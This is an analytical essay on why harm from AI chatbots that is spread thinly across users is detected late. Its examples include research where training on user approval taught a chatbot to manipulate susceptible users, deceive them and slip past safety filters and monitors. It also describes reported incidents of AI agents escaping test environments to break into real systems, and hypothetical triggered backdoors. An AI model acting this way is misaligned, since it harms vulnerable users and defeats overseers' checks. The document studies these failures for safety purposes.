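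Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and properly with the rest. In one comparison, two versions of a cook called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, sent the same message about losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered the independent Mateo help with the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

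A little arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 6. If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, encouragement changes the expected rating by

3p − 6(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Without any information about the user, p is 0.02 and encouragement costs 5.8 points on average, so training would discourage it. But if the notes make p close to 1 for some users, the chatbot gets the best ratings by encouraging those users and nobody else. This policy raises the average rating by only 0.06 points, so the developer would hardly notice a change in satisfaction either.

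The amount of harm to susceptible users hardly depended on how rare they were. The online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that their absolute number may matter more than their share. A model can learn about Paris, for example, even if Paris makes up less than 5 per cent of its training data. If the absolute number does matter more, a large user base makes targeting easier to learn. One in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 12,000 people, though only some of them would ever rate a reply.

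### What a tester would see

If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and the chatbot gives harmful replies to 80 per cent of them and to nobody else, then 1.6 per cent of all users receive harmful replies. A tester using 20 randomly chosen user profiles has a two-in-three chance of including no susceptible user. To be 95 per cent sure of including one, the tester needs about 150 profiles, or about 30,000 if only one user in 10,000 is susceptible.

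Many standard tests include no user profile, so running more of them would not show whether a model singles out susceptible users. In the 2025 published version of their paper, Williams and colleagues gave their models three such tests, on which lower scores are better. The first measures how far a user's suggestion sways the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user likes it, and the third measures how often it completes sentences in a toxic way.

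| Test | Before training | All users susceptible | 2% susceptible | With safety data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in answers | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy in feedback | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Toxicity | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

All four columns concern the therapy setting. When every user was susceptible, two of the three scores got worse, which might have alerted a developer. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores were slightly better than before training.

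A better test would send the same message with different notes, as in the comparison of the two Mateos. When a reader of the online summary suggested adding users' details to the standard tests, one of the researchers guessed that the results would look much worse and that the check would take little effort. But the tester has to know which details to vary. In another version of the experiment, susceptible users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue, and the chatbot learned to target them faster than it had gullible ones. Few testers would think to vary favourite colours. A company could avoid the guesswork by testing with a sample of its real users' notes, but outsiders don't have those.

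### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the test scores, as the last column of the table shows, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than the original.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it failed in two ways.

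In the therapy setting, the judge flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. By the end, the judge was rejecting nearly all of its conversations. The researchers think the chatbot extrapolated. Among the replies that passed the filter, slightly indulgent ones got better ratings than firm ones, so training pushed the chatbot towards more indulgence, well beyond what the filter would accept. If they are right, a developer can't make approval training safe just by deleting every harmful example. The developer would also have to check that users don't consistently prefer the more indulgent of two acceptable replies, which is much harder.

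In the booking setting, the judge caught the lies but missed a subtler tactic. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but had wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After ordinary approval training, the chatbot invented ticket details. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the ticket system had failed.

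Filtering can have this effect without making any single reply more devious. Suppose that 90 of every 100 bad replies are lies and 10 are attempts to discourage the user, and the judge catches 95 per cent of the lies but only 10 per cent of the others. About 4.5 lies and 9 attempts to discourage the user will remain. The subtler tactic then makes up two-thirds of the bad examples used in the next round of training, up from a tenth before filtering.

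The change also lengthens the detection lag, L. Someone with a false booking finds out on arrival and complains, but a user who has decided to skip the festival has no reason to complain and may even be grateful for the advice.

### Concealment that nobody intended

In his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, described the objective as just "get thumbs up from users". The reward didn't depend on whether a tester or developer would notice the harm. The chatbot behaved well with most people because most people gave harmful replies bad ratings, and this also happened to hide the harm from testers. In the booking setting, the filter removed only the harmful behavior that the judge could detect.

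A model can therefore behave in a way that looks like a cover-up without anyone having planned one. Investigators who look for a guilty engineer or an incriminating instruction may find neither, even though the harm is real.

Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal much either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning in private before replying. It nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that a drug would kill the user. The chatbot usually recommended it anyway, in one case reasoning that the doctors were wrong. In rare cases the reasoning mentioned exploiting the user's vulnerability. Such text may not reflect what produces a reply, so it can't establish whether the chatbot had anything like an intention. A monitor that looks for hostile motives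 would miss most of these cases, but one that judges the advice itself would catch the blatant ones.

### How far the result carries over

The simulated users were easier to please with bad advice than most people are. In the overspending scenarios, for example, according to the instructions for rating replies, a susceptible user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so.

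Some evidence suggests that real people reward such replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave favourable ratings to real conversations with Claude that could distort their judgment. Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from apps known to train on user feedback. That training may have contributed, but the apps also offered companionship and may have attracted more vulnerable people.

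The clues were also unusually easy to read. In the 2 per cent experiment, the notes identified the gullible users almost explicitly. In the tests with less obvious clues, half of the users were susceptible. One of these tests had no notes and used opening messages that were hard to tell apart, and the chatbot struggled to distinguish the users until it had a second message. In another, the opening messages were identical, and the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

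None of these tests required the model to find a small minority of susceptible users from faint clues, which is much harder. In the arithmetic above, encouragement raises the model's expected reward only if the odds that a user is susceptible are better than 2 to 1. If half of users are susceptible, a clue needs to be only twice as common among them as among other users, but if 2 per cent are, it needs to be 98 times as common. A single remark will rarely be that informative, though months of remembered conversations might be.

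The model was small by today's standards, and the training covered only one or two replies per conversation. Training on up to ten replies was too unstable to produce more harm. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training the following spring, but the resulting flattery was directed at users in general, so it does not confirm that training on user approval teaches a model to target susceptible users.

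### Later tests, with and without real users

The closest follow-up is *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers simulated conversations between an AI therapist and a mixture of ordinary users and "biased" ones, who approved of bad advice. They trained a slightly newer Llama model of the same size on the users' ratings. On a standard test, the trained model was deceptive in 27.9 per cent of cases when no users were biased, and in 30.5 or 31.1 per cent, depending on the training method, when 10 per cent of users were biased.

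This is weak support. Judging by the paper's percentages, the test had only about 180 questions, so the increase amounts to about five answers and could be chance. The increase was smaller when 20 per cent of users were biased. A separate test of honesty under pressure showed a clearer decline when 5 per cent of users were biased, from 48 to 41 points under one training method. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found more dishonesty after training on biased users' preferences. Both papers measured dishonesty in general and did not test whether the model treated susceptible users differently.

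Companies have also trained models on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used people's "love" reactions to chatbot replies and warned that relying on this signal alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did.

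Meta experimented with signals such as thumbs-up reactions, but found them noisy even after extensive filtering. Paid raters' preferences remained the main reward, and users' reactions only helped select training examples. Relying on paid raters is a safeguard because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can't tailor the reply to that person's weaknesses.

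Meta also caught a problem with its twelfth model, which scored unusually well with the system that predicted people's preferences and used far more emojis. In a week-long A/B test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent, and Meta changed its training methods. A model that kept a susceptible minority talking for longer would have raised engagement depth. Meta screened conversations and replies for safety as well, but Nie and colleagues report their results as averages across users, which can't show whether any version treated a small group differently.

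## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations: what measurement at scale can and cannot see

Finding harm that falls on only a few users requires going through more individual conversations than any team of people could read. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can measure diffuse influence without waiting for families or newspapers to notice it.

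### Three distortions and a scale for them

A conversation can distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and the study covers all three. In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort their value judgments by pressing them to rank jobs above wildlife when they care more about the wildlife. Or it could distort their actions by writing a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

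A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did next. The researchers therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and rated it as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating is mild if the chatbot fails to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgments and actions, the rating depends on how much the user hands over to the chatbot. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while leaving decisions in many areas of life to it is severe.

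The researchers also rated four *amplifying factors*, which may make harm more likely but are not harms themselves: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and readiness to treat it as an authority.

### How the rating worked

No researcher read the 1.5 million conversations, which came from one week in December 2025. The team used Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without exposing them to staff, in four steps:

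1. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or about 7 per cent.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
3. Opus wrote a short description of what the chatbot and the user had done.
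4. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarised each cluster, using illustrative phrases in place of long quotations.

The researchers worked from the ratings and the summaries.

### What the ratings showed

| Distortion of | Severe potential | Approximate number in the sample | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1,100 | 1 in 2,100 |
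| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | 700 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 | 1 in 5,600 |

Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each distortion. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. The 0.076 per cent rate of severe potential to distort beliefs is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent for possible psychosis or mania, because OpenAI counted people in a week and this study counted conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

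The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5 per cent of those about society and culture or about health. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all conversations. A company that checks conversations at random will therefore spend much of its effort on code.

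Claude distorted users' beliefs mainly by agreeing with them, and seldom by making things up. It told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". It declared users' partners narcissistic or abusive after hearing one side of the story. It also wrote complete romantic messages for people and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic stresses in its summary that users usually asked for all this and accepted it with little resistance.

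In about 50 cases, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, and some said "it wasn't me". Another group of about 50 had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some of them ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still believed the theories when the conversation ended.

One cluster closely resembles the invented case of the user who gradually thinks less of a brother. In these conversations, Claude called users' parents and other relatives toxic or manipulative and told users they owed their families nothing. A chatbot's developer can find such conversations if it looks for them.

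### Approval from the people at risk

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps them longer if users rated them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types of distortion. This doesn't prove that people liked being misled, because the rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful one. But if people had noticed the distortion and minded it, approval should have been lower. Thumbs-down ratings are therefore the wrong place for a company to search for this kind of harm.

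Users' approval fell below average when conversations showed signs that their actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, largely because those signs often include regret. Approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Users therefore complain about some harms only after they happen and never complain about others.

The researchers tested whether a developer's own reward model would correct for users' apparent preference for disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answers that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model neither reinforced users' apparent preference nor corrected for it.

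### A rise that nobody could explain

In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose through 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise continued over several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Users were also talking more about high-risk topics, but the rate rose within those topics too.

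The people giving feedback may have changed, or they may have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot. The rise could even be a side effect of better models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are troubling and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, the troubling share rises from 5 per cent to 7 per cent, although the number of troubling conversations hasn't changed.

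Seven months passed between the sharpest rise and publication, a shorter lag than most described so far. But a developer can't tell what to correct if it doesn't know why a figure is rising. And because Anthropic deletes most conversations, nobody can later work out the baseline from ordinary traffic, so the measurement has to be running before the change begins.

Replaying old conversations through several models can separate a change in the model from a change in its users. *DelusionEval* (2026) did this with excerpts from the chats of 18 people. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour 18 percentage points more often than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and the difference remained whichever participant the researchers left out. Eighteen people can't represent all users, but both models responded to the same people's chats, so a change in users can't explain the gap.

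### The arithmetic of rare patterns

If a rare pattern occurs in a share p of conversations, a random sample of n conversations contains no example with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95 per cent chance of including at least one requires about 3/p conversations. For a pattern found in 1 conversation in 10,000, that is about 30,000 conversations. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person 25 working weeks, and that person might well dismiss a single odd case. A 95 per cent chance of including at least five cases requires about 92,000 conversations.

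Changes are even harder to detect. A sample of 1.5 million conversations would contain about 150 cases of the same pattern. Two such samples would typically differ by about 17 cases by chance, so a 10 per cent rise, or 15 cases, would not stand out.

Only software can read on this scale, and its mistakes matter more when the pattern is rare. Take a rater that catches 90 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other conversations. Among a million conversations:

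| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 90 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, or 0.9 per cent.

Opus labelled 1 conversation in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort beliefs, so it can't have wrongly flagged as many as 1 in 100. But the study's figures are accurate only if false alarms were very rare. If Opus had wrongly given this label to 1 per cent of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first filter, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases, roughly as many as it flagged in total.

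### How validation and clustering help

The researchers compared Opus's ratings with those of a person who rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model and the person applied the scales in roughly the same way, but it can't settle how often Opus raises false alarms. By the same 3/p rule, a rater with no false alarms in 50 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of 6 per cent.

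The researchers also tested the first filter on 5,000 conversations from the feedback data. It discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential, so the filter may have made the study's rates slightly too low.

Having a second rater check each flagged conversation would help a great deal. If that rater were as accurate as the first, 81 real cases and 100 false ones would remain from the 10,089 flags in the example above, so 45 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. After a third check, 99 per cent would be right. This works only if the raters make different mistakes, and a second copy of the same model will tend to repeat the errors of the first.

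Clustering can expose such errors because it shows what the flags have in common. One scale was meant to find users who treated Claude as a master or guru. The researchers could see from the summaries, without reading anyone's conversation, that users in the second most common type of flagged case were instead insisting that Claude call *them* master. Some of the flagged conversations had comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code.

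Clusters can also reveal something that nobody was looking for. In about 50 cases, users asked for complete news articles, mostly on political or military subjects, that were meant to evade AI detectors. The rater counted these as potential distortions of the users' own actions, but the articles may have posed a greater risk to their readers. A model writes the summaries, and the researchers found that some did not quite match the conversations. Clustering also can't recover a harmful conversation that the rater never flagged.

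### What one transcript leaves out

The study treated every conversation separately. Someone who complains about a brother every two weeks, and gets a little too much agreement each time, would appear as 26 unconnected, mild conversations a year. A conversation's potential for harm also doesn't show whether harm followed. Many people ignore bad advice, and others act on it but never return to say so. The researchers therefore think their counts of actual distortions are probably lower bounds.

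Logs that people donate can cover months of one person's use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used such logs and found that 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages credited users with grand significance. Donated logs show how a delusion develops but not how common it is, because the donors are not a random sample. The same problem affects *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which started with 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Donors chose what to share, and only 145 transcripts remained after the researchers removed unsuitable role-play and very short exchanges.

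The Anthropic study also covers one company's users in one week. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different people, so the study's rates may not apply to them. The researchers published their rating instructions, which would let other companies repeat the study, but outsiders can't check the original ratings without the conversations.

### Looking for the wrong thing

An automated rater finds what its instructions describe. By March 2025, OpenAI could also measure at scale. Its study with MIT included an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, which OpenAI says involved no human readers. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Studies Emotional Effect of AI Usage* (2025) reports that the study found emotional use was concentrated in a small group and might not show in averages for the whole platform. The analysis looked for emotional engagement, not for the delusions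 that appeared in users' emails to OpenAI's leaders that same month.

One alternative is to derive the topics from the data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did this with 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it began to increase soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues also designed an alarm that checks new posts as they arrive and limits the risk of a false alert, however long it runs. Applied to the old posts, it would have gone off in October 2024, seven months before the public recognised the pattern of delusions.

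That would have been an early warning of emotional attachment, which many of the posters welcomed, and someone would still have had to ask whether the attachment was harmful. The researchers also designed the alarm after they knew the outcome. Still, it needed only public posts, so outsiders could have run it.

Neither method would be good at detecting a faint slant. In the experiment on defence spending, a chatbot moved people's opinions with accurate facts and selective emphasis. A rater that counts nothing milder than uncorrected errors and flattery could mark all of those conversations as harmless, so a million slight nudges in the same direction would score zero. To find them, a developer would have to compare the average slant of many answers with that of another model or an earlier version, even though no single answer looked wrong.

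### A rater from the same family

Opus 4.5 rated conversations involving itself and closely related models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for about 62 per cent of them, Haiku 4.5 for 22 per cent and Opus 4.5 for 13 per cent. If similar training has led all three to treat some type of bad advice as kind and sensible, Opus will not flag it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, though a misaligned model might also evade its rater deliberately.

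A newer model from another company is a better judge. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63 per cent of them, and in 79 per cent of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many of these conversations were a single question and answer, which left the user little chance to object, but even in longer ones users gave no such sign in half of the failures.

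Potts and Sudhof point out that their rater was far more capable than the models it rated, an advantage nobody has when monitoring the newest models. The best rater for a chatbot may be a model released a year or two later, but waiting for it would add that year or two to the detection lag, L.

Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the transcripts, they agreed on whether and how a conversation had failed in 86 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 94 per cent when they worked from a shared report of what several models had noticed in each transcript, but raters who read the same report will agree more often even if the report is wrong.

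### From measurement to correction

Measurement at scale can also shorten the response time, R, by showing a developer where to start. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and identified about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them, and conversations about relationships accounted for the largest number of cases. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back and 9 per cent when they did not.

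Anthropic turned the typical forms of pushback into artificial training conversations about relationships. It then had its next models continue the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions and improved on other topics too.

Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Claude models also graded the replies during training and rated the conversations in the study, so a problem that all of them overlook could have gone undetected. The transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. To find out, Anthropic proposes to interview people after Claude has advised them.

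## Whether thinly spread harm gives the least warning of any AI failure

The detection lags so far range from three days for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o to more than five years for rofecoxib. Understanding why some lags were so much longer than others helps in comparing diffuse harm with other AI failures.

| Case | Odd-looking outcome? | Did the people affected know? | Sudden? | Comparison group? | Who held the data? | L |
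|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot delusions | Yes | Rarely, but relatives did | A trickle, then a surge | No | OpenAI | 4 to 29 months |
| GPT-4o, April version | Yes, to many users | Many did | Yes | Yes, in the A/B test | OpenAI and its users | 3 days (about a month for the milder March version) |
| Thalidomide | Yes | They knew of the injury, not the cause | No | No | Doctors | 4 to 5 years |
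| Rofecoxib | No | They knew of the heart attack, not the cause | No | Only in trials | Merck and the FDA | 5 years 4 months |
| Covert experiments | No | No | No | Yes, at Facebook | The researchers | None: the researchers knew throughout |
| Model trained on approval | Only with susceptible users | Simulated users | No | Yes, the other users | The researchers | None: a laboratory study |
| Anthropic's conversations | Mostly not | Some, afterwards | A rise over months | No | Anthropic | About 7 months |

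### Why some lags lasted days and others years

The two versions of GPT-4o make the best comparison because the company, the product and most of the users were the same. People took three days to notice the sudden April fault and about a month to notice the milder March one. The April version also flattered people more, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of sudden change from the effect of stronger flattery. The delusions fit the same pattern, since people recognised the surge in cases far sooner than the smaller number before it.

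The April version is also the only case where many of the people affected knew both that something was wrong and what was causing it.

The lags in detecting harm from thalidomide and rofecoxib differ by only about a year, even though thalidomide caused rare injuries and rofecoxib caused ordinary heart attacks. The rarity of the injury mattered more for who could notice the harm. Individual doctors could notice it for thalidomide, and researchers running a trial could for rofecoxib.

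Having the data did not help much by itself either. OpenAI had the transcripts of the delusional conversations, Merck had the VIGOR results in 2000, and the surveys behind the Facebook study were complete 13 years before the study came out. In each case, much of the delay came after the evidence existed, because nobody had yet looked at it in the right way.

These explanations rest on very few cases. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only six dated lags, two of them for drugs. Two of the other four may also have largely the same cause. The forum essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* treats GPT-4o's flattery and the delusions that continued after the rollback as a single failure.

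### Grok's loud change and its quiet one

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI made fixes the same day, and the replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI took nearly two days to explain publicly that an employee had made an unauthorised change.

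Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought someone had written the answer into Grok's instructions and made it appear far more often than intended. If so, that mistake exposed the change. The same instruction might have lasted much longer if it had been limited to questions about South Africa.

Grok's political answers shifted less noticeably that summer. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok, recreating the older versions from the instructions xAI had used at the time. By 11 July, updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData (2025), which summarised the results in early September.

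The measurement may therefore have taken nearly two months, but users were quicker. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that they were already accusing Grok of tilting to the right. Grok answers many people in public, where others can compare its replies, so detection would probably be worse in private conversations. The complaints Fortune describes also concerned only the shift to the right, while the Times found a shift to the left as well, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

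### Break-ins that took months to find

In 2026, several AI agents broke into real computer systems and nobody noticed for months, even though a break-in ought to be easier to notice than a political slant.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

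That review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

The breach in Australia took place on 19 June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the later dates from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old runs, but did not email the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September. The agency's staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office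 heard nine days after it was sent. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government had told the public by 24 September.

| Incident | Start | Developer knew | Public knew | Developer's L | Public's L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's off-topic replies | 14 May 2025 | Same day | Same day | Hours | Hours |
| First three Claude break-ins | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
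| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | August | September | About 7 months | About 8 months |
| Medicare breach | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | By 24 September | At most 8 weeks | 14 weeks |

The developer's lag depends on how well it monitors its models, and the public's also depends on how soon the developer tells anyone. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for the last six of the 14 weeks, but the public did not. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

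Lags of this length were common. By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents of misbehaviour by its models. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The most recent incident, from 6 October, was public within ten days, possibly because OpenAI had by then extended its monitoring to all of its training and testing runs of this kind.

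So people don't always notice diffuse harm later than other AI failures, because even an identifiable event can go unnoticed until somebody looks for it. The table's shortest estimate for chatbot delusions is four months, half the time the public took to learn of the fourth Claude break-in.

However, searching is much more likely to uncover a break-in than a thinly spread harm. When Anthropic searched, it found three break-ins in about a day, because each transcript recorded what the model had done. By contrast, rereading individual medical files would not have identified which heart attacks rofecoxib had caused.

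Even a clear event can leave people unsure what went wrong. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that some of it was real and had acted recklessly. Dating recognition from the second judgment adds about six weeks to the lags in the table.

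### Failures that might give no warning

Two other kinds of failure could leave people no time to react. Both are largely conjecture, so invented examples have to do.

A model could have a hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular word, date or situation. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve payments, and it works faultlessly for two years. Then a certain account number appears, and the model approves every payment to it. The bank notices after an hour, but the money can't be recovered after ten minutes, so the warning time is minus 50 minutes. Neither complaints nor averages could have revealed the problem during the two years, because nothing harmful had happened yet.

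The bank could have found it only by testing the model in advance, and such tests are getting harder to trust. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The Claude break-ins come fairly close to a natural example. Nobody had planted a trigger, but Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tested Claude on an exercise that couldn't be solved within the exercise's limits and gave mixed signs of whether the targets were real. When Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents, its live blocking monitors did so reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed one of the most serious cases, because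 the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

In a *sudden loss of control*, a system acts in ways its operators can no longer stop or correct. They might recognise the problem within minutes and still be too late, as in the earlier power grid example, or recognise it only after the system has copied itself somewhere they cannot reach. None of the incidents above went that far. Anthropic found that its models never tried to hide what they had done and never pursued anything beyond the exercise.

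### Recognised last, but with more time left

The table below sets L beside the time to irreversibility, T, for each kind of failure.

| Kind of failure | L | T |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden public change in a chatbot | Hours to 3 days (observed) | Months or years for society (conjecture) |
| Break-in by an agent | 2 to 7 months for the developer, 3 to 8 for the public (observed) | Almost none for copied secrets, longer for most other damage (conjecture) |
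| Diffuse harm with a surge of striking cases | 4 to 29 months (observed) | About a month for one teenager who died (observed); years for society (conjecture) |
| Diffuse rise in a common problem | Over 5 years (observed, for a drug) | None for a patient whose first heart attack was fatal (observed); over 5 years for society to stop further injuries (observed) |
| Faint shift in opinion | Years, or never recognised (conjecture) | Years or decades (conjecture) |
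| Hidden behaviour with a trigger | Minutes to days after the trigger (conjecture) | Minutes to weeks (conjecture) |
| Sudden loss of control | Minutes to weeks (conjecture) | Possibly shorter than L (conjecture) |

Most of the values of T are conjecture, as is every entry in the last three rows, so the table can't prove which failure leaves the least time. But there is reason to expect slow harms to leave more time.

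Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion on some question by g percentage points a year. Pollsters recognise the change when the total reaches D points, and nobody can reverse it once the total reaches H points. Then L = D/g and T = H/g, so the warning time is

T − L = (H − D)/g

Take D as 6 points, roughly what a poll of 1,000 people can reliably detect, and H as 15, which is a pure guess.

| Speed of the shift | L | T | Warning time |
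|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1 point a year | 6 years | 15 years | 9 years |

The slower shift takes three times as long to recognise but leaves three times as much warning. If a correction takes four years, only the slower shift leaves a second chance. The bank in the earlier example had no second chance, even though it recognised its problem about 50,000 times faster than the pollsters would recognise the slower shift.

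People may well recognise diffuse harm later than any other kind of AI failure and still have more time to act than they would after a sudden one. Thalidomide and rofecoxib fit this pattern for society as a whole, because withdrawing each drug after four or five years still prevented further injuries, though it came too late for the people already injured.

The argument fails if H is smaller than D. If a shift in opinion became irreversible at 15 points and pollsters could recognise it only at 20, there would be no warning, however slowly opinion moved. D may also grow over time. People who compare each year only with the one before may never notice a shift of one point a year, just as users might not protest at fifteen small increases in flattery. Slow harms can also become permanent for reasons that have little to do with the size of the shift, which would shorten T.

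R may also be longer for diffuse harm, because a developer can disconnect its tests from the internet in an afternoon but can't restore a million people's habits or friendships that quickly.

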